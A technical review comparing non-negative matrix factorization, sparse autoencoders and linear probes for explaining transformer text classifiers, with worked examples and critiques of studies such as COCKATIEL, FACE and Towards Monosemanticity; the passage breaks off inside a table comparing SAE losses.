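# Interpreting text classifiers by decomposing their activations: matrix factorization, sparse autoencoders and probes compared

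## Text classifiers, their activations and what a decomposition is

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of categories. It might sort news stories into "sports" and "business", or film reviews into "positive" and "negative". Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, do this well. They convert a text into lists of numbers and recompute those lists layer by layer until they produce a label. The numbers are hard to interpret, so inspecting them reveals little about why a story was labeled "business".

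Researchers therefore look for directions in the space of those numbers that match concepts a person could name, such as praise of the acting or a run of match statistics. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) compute such directions from the numbers alone, while a linear probe starts from a concept that someone has already chosen and labelled. Researchers disagree about which method explains a classifier best, and part of the disagreement is over what to measure.

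### From a text to a label

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) uses the example of a model that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. The model is a version of BERT, a transformer from 2018. It splits an article into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token gets a vector of 768 numbers, and every layer computes a new vector for each token, using attention to mix in information from other tokens. The vector at a given layer is the token's activation at that layer. The model then outputs one score per class and labels the article with the highest-scoring class.

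Because of the mixing, an activation describes a token in its context, not the word alone. Kerrigan and colleagues encountered this in the tool they built for exploring such a model, where a user who copied a few words out of an article and tested them alone could get different values than the same words had in the full text.

To label a whole text, the model needs one vector that represents all of it. The position of that vector depends on the type of transformer. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that in an encoder such as BERT, every token can attend to every other, while in a decoder, the type behind ChatGPT, a token can attend only to what came before it. BERT adds an extra token called CLS (for "classification") to the start of every text. CLS doesn't represent any word in the text, and its vector is the input to the final classifier. According to *MaxPoolBERT* (2025), this vector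 must therefore contain all the necessary information from the entire sequence.

A decoder's tokens can't attend to later ones, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole text. *From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification* (2026) classifies medical notes from this vector. When a decoder writes its label as the next word, the vector used is that of the token just before the label. Using the last token is convenient but perhaps not the best choice. *RELISH* (2026), a paper on predicting numbers from text, cites work in which the average of all the token vectors gave better predictions than the last one.

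What remains is the classification head. In its simplest form, which *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency* (2025) uses on a decoder, it is a single formula:

p = softmax(Mh + b)

Here h is the summarizing vector and M is a table with one row of weights per class. Multiplying M by h gives a raw score for each class, adding b shifts the scores, and softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to one. *BERT* (2018) introduced the model and presented it as needing just one added output layer of this kind for a new task.

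### Cutting the model in two

To study a classifier's activations, researchers split it at some layer and write it as f = g∘h, where h maps a text to its activation and g maps the activation to a label. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) make the split just before the end. For DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, h returns the CLS vector. For the decoder Llama-3-8B, which they prompt for a label without further training, g is only the last operation, which converts a vector into scores for possible next words, limited to the class names. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) define the same split for an arbitrary layer.

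The position of the cut between h and g affects what a decomposition can find. After a late cut, g is simple enough that its arithmetic can be followed by hand, but the network has already grouped texts of the same class together, and much of the processing that grouped them is inside h. An earlier cut leaves more of the processing to g, which makes g harder to follow.

Running h on n texts and stacking the results gives a table A with n rows and p columns, where p is the length of an activation. Le Bail and colleagues use one row per text, taken from the summarizing token. Kerrigan and colleagues use one row per token, so an article fills many rows, and they count a component as present in an article if at least one token expresses it. Both groups train sparse autoencoders, but any comparison has to allow for the fact that Le Bail's components describe whole messages while Kerrigan's describe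 words in context.

The columns of A are often hard to interpret individually because each column belongs to one neuron, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that runs across many neurons, so that every neuron takes part in many concepts. On this view, a weighted combination of neurons can isolate a concept that no single neuron does.

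### One equation under several constraints

Suppose there are k such directions, w₁ to w_k. A decomposition describes the activation of text i as a mixture of them:

aᵢ ≈ uᵢ₁w₁ + uᵢ₂w₂ + … + uᵢₖwₖ

The number uᵢⱼ is the score of text i on direction j, and a direction together with its scores is a component. Putting the directions into a table W and the scores into a table U gives A ≈ UWᵀ for all texts at once. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that the methods then in use for image models all minimize the sum of squared differences between A and UWᵀ, and differ in the constraints they place on U and W.

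Those restrictions matter more than they may seem to, because a good fit does not by itself pick out any particular directions. Take two components with scores u₁ and u₂. One can replace w₁ and w₂ by their sum and their difference and adjust the scores to match:

u₁w₁ + u₂w₂ = ½(u₁ + u₂)(w₁ + w₂) + ½(u₁ − u₂)(w₁ − w₂)

Both decompositions reconstruct the activation equally well. If w₁ stood for praise of the acting and w₂ for complaints about the plot, the new directions would stand for blends of the two with no obvious name. The same holds for k components and any invertible mixing of them. The choice of directions therefore depends on the constraint each method imposes, which reflects an assumption about what meaningful directions look like.

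| Method | Directions (W) | Scores (U) | Number of components |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | Cluster centres | One component per text | Chosen in advance |
| PCA and SVD | At right angles, in order of greatest variance | Any sign, mostly non-zero | At most p |
| ICA | Not required to be at right angles | Statistically independent | At most p |
| NMF | No negative entries | No negative entries | Chosen in advance |
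| SAE | No sign restriction | Computed by a network, few non-zero | Usually more than p |

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average activation and then finds the direction along which the texts differ most. The second direction is the one with the greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Singular value decomposition (SVD), in the form Poché and colleagues use, skips the subtraction and therefore measures spread from zero. No other set of k directions reconstructs the table with less error. Fel and colleagues compared reconstruction errors on an image classifier, ResNet50, where PCA left a relative error of 0.54 and K-means, which allows each image only one component, left 0.66. But variance is a doubtful guide to meaning. They point out that a concept present in every example, such as dog heads in a set of dog photographs, contributes no variance,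 so PCA may miss it. PCA's reconstructions can also contain negative values at a layer whose real outputs are never negative.

Independent component analysis (ICA) chooses directions so that a text's score on one component gives no information about its score on another. This fails if the scores follow bell curves, because independent bell-curve scores of equal spread look the same after any rotation, so no set of axes stands out. If at most one score is bell-shaped, the directions are unique apart from trivial changes such as their order, a classical result that Squires and Ravikumar (2026) re-derive in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*. Notions in text may not be independent. For example, reviewers who praise the acting presumably praise the directing more often than other reviewers do.

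In NMF, both tables contain only non-negative numbers, so components can only add to one another. The activations must also be non-negative, which many transformers do not produce without modification.

An SAE is a small neural network with one hidden layer. The first half computes the scores from an activation, and the second half rebuilds the activation from the scores. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the first half as non-linear and the second as linear. The linear second half makes an SAE a case of A ≈ UWᵀ. Each hidden unit is a component, which SAE researchers call a feature. In the news classifier of Kerrigan and colleagues, the hidden layer has 6,144 units for activations of 768 numbers, and only 8 units may be non-zero for any one token. The rationale, according to *Position* (2025), is that a whole dataset may span many concepts while a single sentence contains very few.

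With eight times as many directions as dimensions, an activation has infinitely many exact reconstructions, but sparsity can make the reconstruction unique. Suppose each text uses at most s directions. Two different sets of scores can then give the same activation only if subtracting one from the other leaves a combination of at most 2s directions that sums to zero. If no such combination exists, the scores are unique. Squires and Ravikumar prove that under this condition the directions are also unique, up to order and scale, given unlimited data that has this structure. Ordinary SAEs do not impose the condition, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

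Every method in the table minimizes an error that weights all differences between A and UWᵀ equally, although later layers may discard much of what an activation contains. Le Bail and colleagues therefore prefer to measure completeness by replacing the activation with its reconstruction, running g on it and counting how often the label stays the same. A decomposition can have a large error and still be complete if g doesn't use the lost information, and a small error can flip a label if it affects information that g relies on.

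### From components to an explanation

A person can't use a table of directions on its own. Poché and colleagues separate three steps: extracting the components, estimating how much each one influences the classifier, and interpreting them for a reader.

The second step is simplest when the cut comes just before a linear head. Write m_c for the row of M that belongs to class c. Substituting the mixture for h in the formula for the head gives

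raw score of class c ≈ u₁(m_c·w₁) + … + uₖ(m_c·wₖ) + b_c

PCA and ICA also add a constant for the average they subtracted. Each component's contribution to a raw class score is how strongly the text expresses the component multiplied by how far its direction points toward the class. Poché and colleagues compute importance by multiplying the component's strength in the text by the slope of the output with respect to that strength. For a raw class score, this equals the component's contribution. Le Bail and colleagues measure a component's causal influence by setting it to a constant, such as zero, and recording the change in the output. At a linear head, the two calculations agree on raw class scores. When the activations come from an earlier layer, the results can differ, because a slope describes the effect of a tiny change and removing a component is usually a larger change.

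The third step is to describe a direction in words. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) defines a concept as a notion that natural language can describe, and the equation does not guarantee that a component will match one. Kerrigan and colleagues display the passages that score highest on a component. Poché and colleagues also try listing the five words that score highest, which takes less work. One of their examples uses NMF with 20 components on a model that predicts people's occupations from short biographies. The list for one component is "attorneys, attorney, lawyers, lawyer, counsel", and the list for another is "faith, elizabeth, henry, kelly, london".

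The second list could mean that the direction mixes unrelated concepts, that the direction is meaningful but the five words summarize it poorly, or that the classifier does respond to names. An evaluator can't distinguish these possibilities by looking only at the finished explanation. They can check whether the texts that express a component are similar in meaning (its coherence), or whether a reader given the explanation can predict the classifier's outputs on new texts (its simulatability). A component may do well on one and badly on the other.

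### Starting from the concept instead

All of the decompositions above are unsupervised. They find directions first, and someone then tries to name them. A probe starts with a named concept and finds a direction for it. A researcher collects texts with and without the concept, runs h on both groups, and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The direction perpendicular to the boundary then represents the concept. Kim and colleagues defined "concept activation vectors" this way for image models in 2018. The text classifier's classification head is a linear classifier of the same form, trained on the text classifier's own categories.

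A probe is not trained to reconstruct A, and it needs no naming step because the labels already name the concept. But someone has to think of the concept and find examples of it, so a probe cannot find a concept that nobody thought to label. Poché and colleagues also warn that building such datasets often introduces substantial human bias.

Advocates of NMF hold that a reader understands a decision best as a sum of a few parts, none of which can cancel another. Advocates of SAEs reply that a body of text contains far more concepts than a short list can hold, but each text contains only a few, so the list should be long and only a few of its entries should be active for each text. Those who prefer probes see no need to reconstruct the full activations when the question concerns one concept. They argue that a linear classifier trained on labeled examples of that concept will show directly whether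 the activations carry it.

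## The case for non-negative matrix factorization

Advocates of NMF argue that a classifier needs few concepts. A sentiment model only has to tell two classes apart, and ten or twenty components may cover most of what it uses to do that. They add that a computer can fit so few components in minutes. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) developed the approach for image classifiers, and *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to text.

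Advocates value non-negativity because it makes a sum easy to read, but it also affects which directions the method finds. Suppose a neuron has an activation of zero on some text. PCA can produce that zero by adding a large positive term and an equally large negative one. NMF has no negative terms, so every term must be zero. Each component is therefore either absent from the text or doesn't involve that neuron. Zeros are common in networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero, so Fel and colleagues expect the constraint to push both tables toward sparsity, with few neurons in each direction and few components in each text. According to *Sparks of Explainability*, NMF reconstructs activations less accurately than PCA and is less sparse than K-means, but it produces particularly interpretable concepts.

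Fel and colleagues tested whether such components help people predict a model's decisions. Participants studied images with the model's predictions and an explanation, then predicted its decisions on new images. Each group's score was its accuracy divided by that of participants who had studied without explanations. For a model that separates huskies from wolves, the components scored 1.53, against 1.34 for the best heatmap method, which marks the pixels that mattered. For a model that classifies leaves, the scores were 1.15 and 1.13. For two species of fox, the components scored 0.87, so the explanation made participants less accurate. This is good evidence for concept explanations on some image tasks. It is weaker evidence for non-negativity, because the only other concept method tested was ACE, which uses clustering, and no group saw components from PCA or ICA.

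*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library for explaining language models, includes an example that uses a variant of NMF to fit 20 components to activations from 100 news articles. A second language model then labels the components, and the whole run takes under three minutes on a consumer graphics card. Poché, Mullor and colleagues warn that large SAEs can take hours, but those jobs are very different in size from the example. Most of the time in a run like the example's also goes to computing activations and scoring importance, which other decompositions need too. The example's output is repetitive. Five of the first ten labels are near-synonyms, among them "Entity Names", "Entity References" and "Proper Nouns or Named Entities", although the labeling model may be the cause.

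### COCKATIEL step by step

Jourdan and colleagues first collect the texts that the classifier assigns to one class, correctly or not. Fel and colleagues explain that the aim is to understand the model, and that using only correct decisions would hide its biases and failures. Jourdan and colleagues then cut the texts into excerpts, which can be whole texts, clauses, or sentences of at least six words. An excerpt should be long enough to express an idea but short enough to contain only one, and they consider one or two words too unfocused. The first part of the classifier, h, turns each excerpt into a row of A.

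The second step is the factorization, which looks for the tables U and W that minimize

½‖A − UWᵀ‖², with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

The error is half the sum of squared differences between the activations and their reconstruction. No known algorithm finds the best pair of tables efficiently in all cases. But when one table is fixed, finding the other is a least-squares problem with non-negative unknowns, which a computer can solve reliably. The usual algorithm therefore alternates between the tables until the error stops falling. The resulting solution may not be the best and may depend on the starting values. Scoring a new text is quicker because W stays fixed and only the scores are unknown.

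Suppose, for example, that a layer has three neurons and NMF has found two directions: w₁ = (2, 0, 1) for praise of the acting and w₂ = (0, 2, 1) for complaints about the plot. The positive logit, which is the raw score for the positive class, is a₁ − a₂ + 0.5, and the label is positive when the logit is above zero. As in *ConSim* by Poché and colleagues, this example uses one factorization for all texts instead of one per class.

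| Sentence | Scores (u₁, u₂) | Activation | Positive logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (4, 0, 2) | 4.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 2, 1) | −1.5 |
| 3 | (1, 2) | (2, 4, 3) | −1.5 |

The third activation is w₁ plus twice w₂. Without the non-negativity constraint, the sum and difference of the two directions would fit the table equally well, but NMF rules out the difference, (2, −2, 0), because it has a negative entry. Apart from changes of order and scale, no other pair of non-negative directions fits this example exactly, because sentences 1 and 2 each express a single component and each direction has a zero where the other does not. Real data may contain no sentences that express only one component, and Fel and colleagues note that the factorization is generally not unique.

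Components that make sense to a person may not be the ones the classifier uses, so the third step ranks them by their causal influence. Jourdan and colleagues multiply each score by a random number between 0 and 1, called a mask, rebuild the activation from the masked scores and run the rest of the classifier on it. A mask of 0 removes the component and a mask of 1 leaves it intact. If Y is the output and Mⱼ the mask on component j, the component's total Sobol index is

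Sⱼ = E[Var(Y | all masks except Mⱼ)] / Var(Y)

This quantity is the output's variance as Mⱼ changes with the other masks held fixed, averaged over the possible values of the other masks and divided by the output's total variance.

For sentence 3, the masked scores are M₁ and 2M₂, so the masked activation has a₁ = 2M₁ and a₂ = 4M₂, and the logit is

Y = 2M₁ − 4M₂ + 0.5

If the masks are independent and each has variance v, the variance of Y is 20v, with 4v from M₁ and 16v from M₂. The indices are therefore 4/20 = 0.2 for praise of the acting and 16/20 = 0.8 for complaints about the plot. Removing the components one at a time gives the same ranking. Without the complaints, the logit rises from −1.5 to 2.5 and the label flips, while without the praise, it falls to −3.5 and the label stays negative.

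The index has no sign, so a reader cannot tell from 0.8 that the complaints push the classifier away from "positive". It also exaggerates differences. The two components contribute 2 and −4 to the logit, so one contribution is twice the size of the other, but their indices differ by a factor of four because variance scales with the square of the contribution. Advocates promise that components only add, which is true of the activation, but a classification head can have negative weights, so components can still offset each other in the decision, as these two partly do.

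Total Sobol indices are most useful when components interact. If the output were M₁ × M₂, with both masks spread evenly between 0 and 1, each index would be 4/7. They add up to more than one because the interaction counts toward both. Fel and colleagues prefer the indices to slopes because a neural network's slopes are noisy, especially at layers far from the output. These advantages are smaller for COCKATIEL, which cuts the model between the two layers of the classification head, so only one linear layer remains. For a raw class score, a component's total Sobol index on a given text is then its squared contribution divided by the sum of all the squared contributions, which can be calculated without random masks.

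The last step uses occlusion to find the words that affect each component. Jourdan and colleagues remove one word or clause from the text, run the text through h again and record how far the component's score falls. The method treats the attention layers as a black box and needs one run per word or clause. The displays color each word by the component it affects most, with darker shades for larger effects. The researchers then name each component by hand and acknowledge that another person might choose a different name.

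Their formula for this step can give wrong scores because it fits one direction at a time and ignores the others. In the example, sentence 3 scores 1.4 on w₁ instead of 1, and 2.2 on w₂ instead of 2, because both directions use the third neuron and each fit attributes all of that neuron's activation to its own direction. Suppose that removing the word "dull" lowers the complaint score from 2 to 1 and leaves the praise score at 1, so that the activation becomes (2, 2, 2). The separate fits then give 1.2 for both directions. Because the fitted praise score falls from 1.4 to 1.2, "dull" appears to carry 0.2 of the praise of the acting, although the true praise score has not changed. Fitting all the scores together, as Fel and colleagues do for images, avoids this error.

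### Tests on beer and film reviews

Jourdan and colleagues used a collection of beer reviews to test whether the components match human concepts. They trained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, to predict whether a reviewer's overall rating was above 3 out of 5. For another purpose, annotators had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste in 994 reviews from the same collection. The researchers did not use these annotations in training. For each aspect, they searched for the component that best predicted where the marked passages were.

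They compared the results with methods that build explanation into the model by training it to select passages of a text and predict the label from them. The strongest of these was ConRAT, from 2021. In the table below, precision is the share of the text a method selected that annotators had also marked, recall is the share of the marked text that the method selected, and F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. All values are percentages, for the setting with 20 components.

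| | COCKATIEL | ConRAT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the classifier | 95.2 | 91.4 |
| Average precision | 40.6 | 43.8 |
| Average recall | 58.4 | 39.7 |
| Average F1 | 47.0 | 40.9 |
| F1, appearance | 69.4 | 55.3 |
| F1, aroma | 37.7 | 33.6 |
| F1, palate | 32.4 | 32.3 |
| F1, taste | 48.4 | 42.4 |

Jourdan and colleagues write that their method, COCKATIEL, beats all others in precision, recall and F1, but at this setting ConRAT's average precision is higher. COCKATIEL leads in average F1 because of its recall. Its components pick out more of the marked text, but also more unmarked text. On taste, it finds 73.3% of the marked text at a precision of 36.1%, while ConRAT finds 33.9% at a precision of 56.5%. More than half of the lead in average F1 comes from appearance alone, and the methods tie on palate.

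When the setting was lowered from 20 to 10, COCKATIEL's average F1 was 45.5 and ConRAT's was 23.8. That gap is hard to interpret because ConRAT's recall fell from 39.7 to 17.6 while COCKATIEL's stayed at 58.4, which suggests that the setting restricted the two methods differently.

A more serious objection is that the researchers picked the best component for each aspect using the same annotated reviews they then used to score it. With many candidates, one may match an aspect partly by luck, and this method counts that luck as success. They could have avoided this by choosing components on half of the reviews and scoring them on the other half. The evaluation follows the one designed for ConRAT, so ConRAT may have had the same advantage, but the absolute scores are probably too high. Choosing components this way also requires annotations, which an unsupervised method is supposed to do without.

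The comparison also varies the model along with the explanation method. Jourdan and colleagues say that the rival methods need simple architectures, which perform worse than transformers, and none of the rivals reached COCKATIEL's accuracy. A better model may represent appearance and taste more distinctly, whichever method decomposes its activations. The rivals other than ConRAT had an advantage too, because they were trained on separate ratings for each aspect, while COCKATIEL's classifier was trained only on the overall rating. A fair test of NMF would apply several decomposition methods to the same RoBERTa model.

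Jourdan and colleagues note that even a perfect match with the annotations would not show that the classifier uses these components. They tested whether it does on IMDB, a set of 50,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. In the deletion test, they removed components from the most important to the least and tracked the fall in the model's output. In the insertion test, they added them back in the same order. They repeated both tests on 10 sets of 10,000 reviews. Following the Sobol ranking changed the output faster than following a random order, and much faster than following the reverse ranking.

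These curves are better evidence for the ranking of the components than for the components themselves. The Sobol index measures how the output responds to masking a component, and deletion is a form of masking, so the two should largely agree. The result also doesn't require NMF. When Fel and colleagues ran similar tests on images, Sobol indices ordered components better than slopes did, whether the components came from NMF, PCA or ICA.

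The IMDB model fits the idea that a classifier needs few concepts, since three components for each class account for most of the importance. In an LSTM, an older type of network, a single component dominated each class. Jourdan and colleagues named the IMDB model's three positive components "the favorite movie", "technically good/interesting movie" and a good comedy or family film, and the three negative ones "the worst movie", "middling movie" and "boring movie". Several of these names are degrees of approval and come close to restating the label. Fel and colleagues describe a possible cause in image models, where the last layers merge different concepts of the same class. Their remedy is to take the examples that score highest on a vague component and factorize those examples' activations again at an earlier layer. In a test with 37 non-experts, this raised the share who could spot the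 odd image out from 61% to 67%.

### A penalty for changed predictions

The Sobol ranking and the deletion test both run the classifier on reconstructed activations. If the classifier's prediction on the reconstruction differs from its prediction on the original, the explanation describes a prediction the classifier didn't make on the original. NMF does nothing to prevent this. For sentence 3, whose activation is (2, 4, 3), the reconstructions (3, 5, 3) and (3, 3, 3) both have a squared error of 2. The first leaves the logit at −1.5, but the second raises it to 0.5 and flips the label.

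Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, add a penalty for such changes. With g as the part of the classifier after the cut, they minimize

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(g(A) ‖ g(UWᵀ))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the classifier assigns the same probabilities to the original and the reconstruction, and grows as the probabilities differ more. The weight λ sets how much this penalty counts relative to the reconstruction error. The penalty makes completeness part of the fitting rather than a later check. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities, the absolute differences between them add up to at most √(2·KL).

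All the experiments used images. Bhusal and colleagues explained two convolutional networks, ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2, on 10 classes from ImageNet, 5 from COCO and 4 attributes from the face dataset CelebA. On COCO's "train" class, reconstructions from CRAFT kept only 40% of ResNet-34's correct labels, while those from FACE kept all of them. On CelebA, FACE cut ResNet-34's average divergence from 0.110 to 0.021, which limits the average total change in the probabilities to about 0.2. On ImageNet, the divergence only fell from 0.240 to 0.220, which limits the average total change to 0.66 out of a possible 2, so the predictions could still shift substantially.

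FACE optimizes for low divergence, so a good result on that measure is unsurprising. The deletion test is more independent, and on ImageNet with ResNet-34, FACE scored 0.891 on it, against 0.752 for CRAFT. Bhusal and colleagues also varied the number of components and found that the gains on ImageNet and COCO flattened after about 25. That supports using a short list of components for each class, although 25 per class adds up to thousands for a model with hundreds of classes.

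One drawback of FACE is that the right λ depends heavily on the data. In the test of the number of components, Bhusal and colleagues set it to 10⁻⁵ for ImageNet and COCO and to 10⁵ for CelebA. They also averaged their results over correctly classified images only, a restriction that Fel and colleagues warn against. They ran no study with human readers, so it is unclear whether the penalty makes components harder to understand. For "gray hair", CRAFT's top component showed hair while FACE's showed parts of the face. Bhusal and colleagues take this as evidence of what the network really uses, but a reader may find FACE's component harder to name.

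### When activations can be negative

Bhusal and colleagues consider their method suitable only for convolutional networks. NMF in general is hard to apply to transformers because most of their activations can be negative, and non-negative terms cannot add up to a negative number. Image researchers have adapted the factorization to the network. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025), for instance, uses NMF for networks with ReLU and semi-NMF for vision transformers.

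Jourdan and colleagues instead inserted a ReLU after the first layer of RoBERTa's classification head and fine-tuned the model, so that the factorized activations were never negative. Fine-tuning matters because setting negative activations to zero alone would discard information that the next layer had learned to use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that such preprocessing can distort the structure of the activations.

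The modified classifier was accurate on the beer reviews, but Jourdan and colleagues do not compare it with the same model without the ReLU. They present COCKATIEL as needing no new model, which is true only for networks that already have a suitable layer. If a classifier already in use lacks one, the components describe a modified copy of it. Adding a ReLU inside the head also means taking the activations close to the output, where concepts may already have merged.

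In 2010 Ding, Li and Jordan published two variants of NMF that don't require changing the model. Semi-NMF keeps the scores non-negative but lets the directions have entries of either sign. Convex NMF is more restrictive. It requires each direction to be a weighted average of activations from the data, with non-negative weights, so a direction can have negative entries if the activations do.

The three sentences show what we lose with semi-NMF. Suppose we replace w₁ with v₁ = w₁ − w₂ = (2, −2, 0) and keep w₂. The sentences then have scores (2, 2), (0, 1) and (1, 3), all non-negative, and the reconstruction is still exact. But in sentence 1, the second neuron's zero is now the sum of −4 from v₁ and 4 from w₂, a cancellation that NMF prevents. In the same sentence, the score of w₂, the direction for complaints about the plot, rises from 0 to 2 and its Sobol index from 0 to 0.2, although the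 text, the activation and the logit are the same. For sentence 3, the indices change from 0.2 and 0.8 to about 0.31 and 0.69.

Convex NMF could not return v₁, because no weighted average of the three activations points in that direction. It would return (4, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 1), the activations of sentences 1 and 2, which are the original directions up to scale. It would also list the texts that make up each direction. But it recovers the original directions only because each component appears alone in a sentence. Without sentence 1, every average of the remaining activations would include some complaint about the plot, so convex NMF could not recover the direction for praise. Reviews that mix several topics may cause the same problem, and cutting them into short excerpts should reduce it.

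Semi-NMF has had more use on transformers. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) adopts it because the model's representations can be negative, and adds a penalty on the scores so that few are active at once. Given the directions W, the scores of a new activation a are the vector u ≥ 0 that minimizes

‖a − uWᵀ‖² + λ‖u‖₁

The last term is λ times the sum of the scores. The objective is close to that of a sparse autoencoder, but semi-NMF computes the scores by solving a small optimization problem for each text instead of using a trained network.

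### Semi-NMF against sparse autoencoders

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, compared semi-NMF with SAEs on three text-generating models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. They decomposed neuron activations in the MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately, into 100 to 400 components. They kept only the largest 1% of the entries in each component, so that each one is a small group of neurons that act together. They then multiplied each component by the MLP's output weights to convert it into a direction in the layer's output.

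The researchers first tested whether a component responds to the concept it seems to represent. They used GPT-4o-mini to describe each component from the texts that activated it most. They then generated five sentences expressing the description and five neutral ones, and compared how closely the activations in each group aligned with the component's direction. More than 75% of the semi-NMF components aligned better with the sentences about their concept. Semi-NMF did about as well as large public SAEs, sometimes better, and it outperformed SAEs of the same size trained on the same data.

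The second test was steering. The researchers prompted the model with "I think that", amplified or reversed one component, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the continuations for fluency and for how strongly they expressed the concept. For each component they generated 112 continuations at various strengths and kept the best result. Semi-NMF outperformed the SAEs at every layer tested and often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation of texts without a concept from the average of texts with it.

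However, the scores are low in absolute terms. In a separate check of different starting values, average combined ratings for concept and fluency ranged from 0.10 to 0.47 across layers, on a scale with a maximum of 2. Most components therefore steered the text weakly or made it less fluent.

A smaller experiment on GPT-2 Large gives clearer evidence of causal influence. Shafran and colleagues found components for the days of the week and separated the neurons shared by all seven from those unique to each day. Amplifying the shared neurons raised the model's raw scores for all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons unique to Sunday raised the score for "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered the other six. The separation was imperfect, since amplifying Thursday's neurons also raised the score for "Wednesday" slightly.

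Both comparisons with SAEs are open to objection. The public SAEs are far larger than the semi-NMF decompositions, and for steering, Shafran and colleagues used all 100 semi-NMF components but a random sample of 100 SAE features. A random feature may represent something narrow that is hard to express in a short continuation. The smaller SAEs had the same data and number of components as semi-NMF. That comparison is controlled, but SAEs usually have thousands of features and far more training data, so the result shows that semi-NMF is better when components and data are scarce.

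Those conditions are common when explaining a classifier, but none of the models in the study was a classifier. Steering tests whether a direction can make a model write about a concept, whereas explaining a classifier requires finding components whose removal changes the label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes semi-NMF as competitive with SAEs in small evaluations and notes that systematic large-scale comparisons are still limited. Shafran and colleagues used fewer than 500 components and leave open whether their method works with thousands.

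## The case for sparse autoencoders

The semi-NMF decompositions that Shafran and colleagues tested had at most 400 components, which advocates of sparse autoencoders consider too few. If a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, as the superposition hypothesis holds, a factorization with fewer components than neurons can't give every concept its own direction and has to merge some. An SAE can have many times more features than the layer has neurons, so it could represent those concepts separately.

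A layer with two neurons might represent three concepts: w₁ = (1, 0) for praise of the acting, w₂ = (0, 1) for complaints about the plot, and w₃ = (0.6, 0.8) for comparisons with the book. A review that only compares the film with the book might have the activation (3, 4), which is 5w₃. A factorization with components w₁ and w₂ reconstructs this activation as 3w₁ + 4w₂. It therefore describes the review as a mixture of praise and complaints, although the review contains neither. The reconstruction error is zero, so it doesn't reveal the mistake.

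Adding w₃ to the list creates a different problem, because (3, 4) now has many exact descriptions, including 3w₁ + 4w₂ and 5w₃. SAE training favors 5w₃ because it has fewer active features, on the assumption that each text expresses few concepts. If reviewers regularly praised the acting and criticized the plot in this proportion, 5w₃ would be the wrong description even though it is sparser.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the idea to a one-layer transformer. One of its 512 neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on the neurons' activations and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. They used SAEs instead of stronger algorithms for finding sparse descriptions because SAEs scale easily to billions of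 activations, and because a very powerful algorithm might recover concepts that the network itself cannot extract. An SAE resembles the network's own layers, so it should have about the same power.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) compared SAEs with other decompositions on two small language models. A larger language model described each feature from texts that activated it, then used that description to predict its activations on other texts. Each feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and real activations. In the early layers, SAE features scored well above components from PCA and ICA. The advantage shrank with depth, and by layer 4 ICA matched them. In the final layer, SAEs were barely better than the alternatives.

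That decline is a problem for explaining classifiers, since researchers often take activations close to the output. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the measurement may be part of the cause, because late features are often best explained by their effect on the output and the describing model was given only the input texts. The scores also need careful interpretation because a description can predict a feature well even when the feature mixes two concepts. Of the first five features in layer 1, the one with the highest score, 0.57, responded to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names.

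They also tested how features causally influence the model's predictions, using sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to supply the recipient's name. They replaced feature scores from one sentence with scores from a version that had a different name, and counted how many replacements it took to move the prediction toward the new name. SAE features required fewer replacements than PCA components. But like Bricken and colleagues, they worked with models that predict the next word. A classifier with four labels may not need more concepts than it has neurons, in which case superposition gives less reason to use a long list of features.

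### How an SAE computes its scores

The encoder computes scores u from an activation a, and the decoder turns the scores into a reconstruction â:

u = ReLU(E(a − b) + t)

â = b + u₁w₁ + u₂w₂ + … + uₘwₘ

Here m is the number of features, and E is a table of weights with one row for each. The vector b is a learned baseline, which the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end, and t holds a learned offset for each feature. Because of the ReLU, each feature is either inactive or positive. In the version from 2023, training minimizes

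‖a − â‖² + λ(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₘ)

The second term is the L1 penalty, which also appears in the sparse version of semi-NMF. Cunningham and colleagues keep all directions at the same length. Otherwise, training could double the length of a direction and halve its scores, which would lower the penalty without making the scores sparser.

For the book comparison, with λ = 1 and a baseline of zero, three sets of scores compare as follows.

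| Description of (3, 4) | Scores (u₁, u₂, u₃) | Squared error | L1 penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, exact | (3, 4, 0) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| One feature, exact | (0, 0, 5) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
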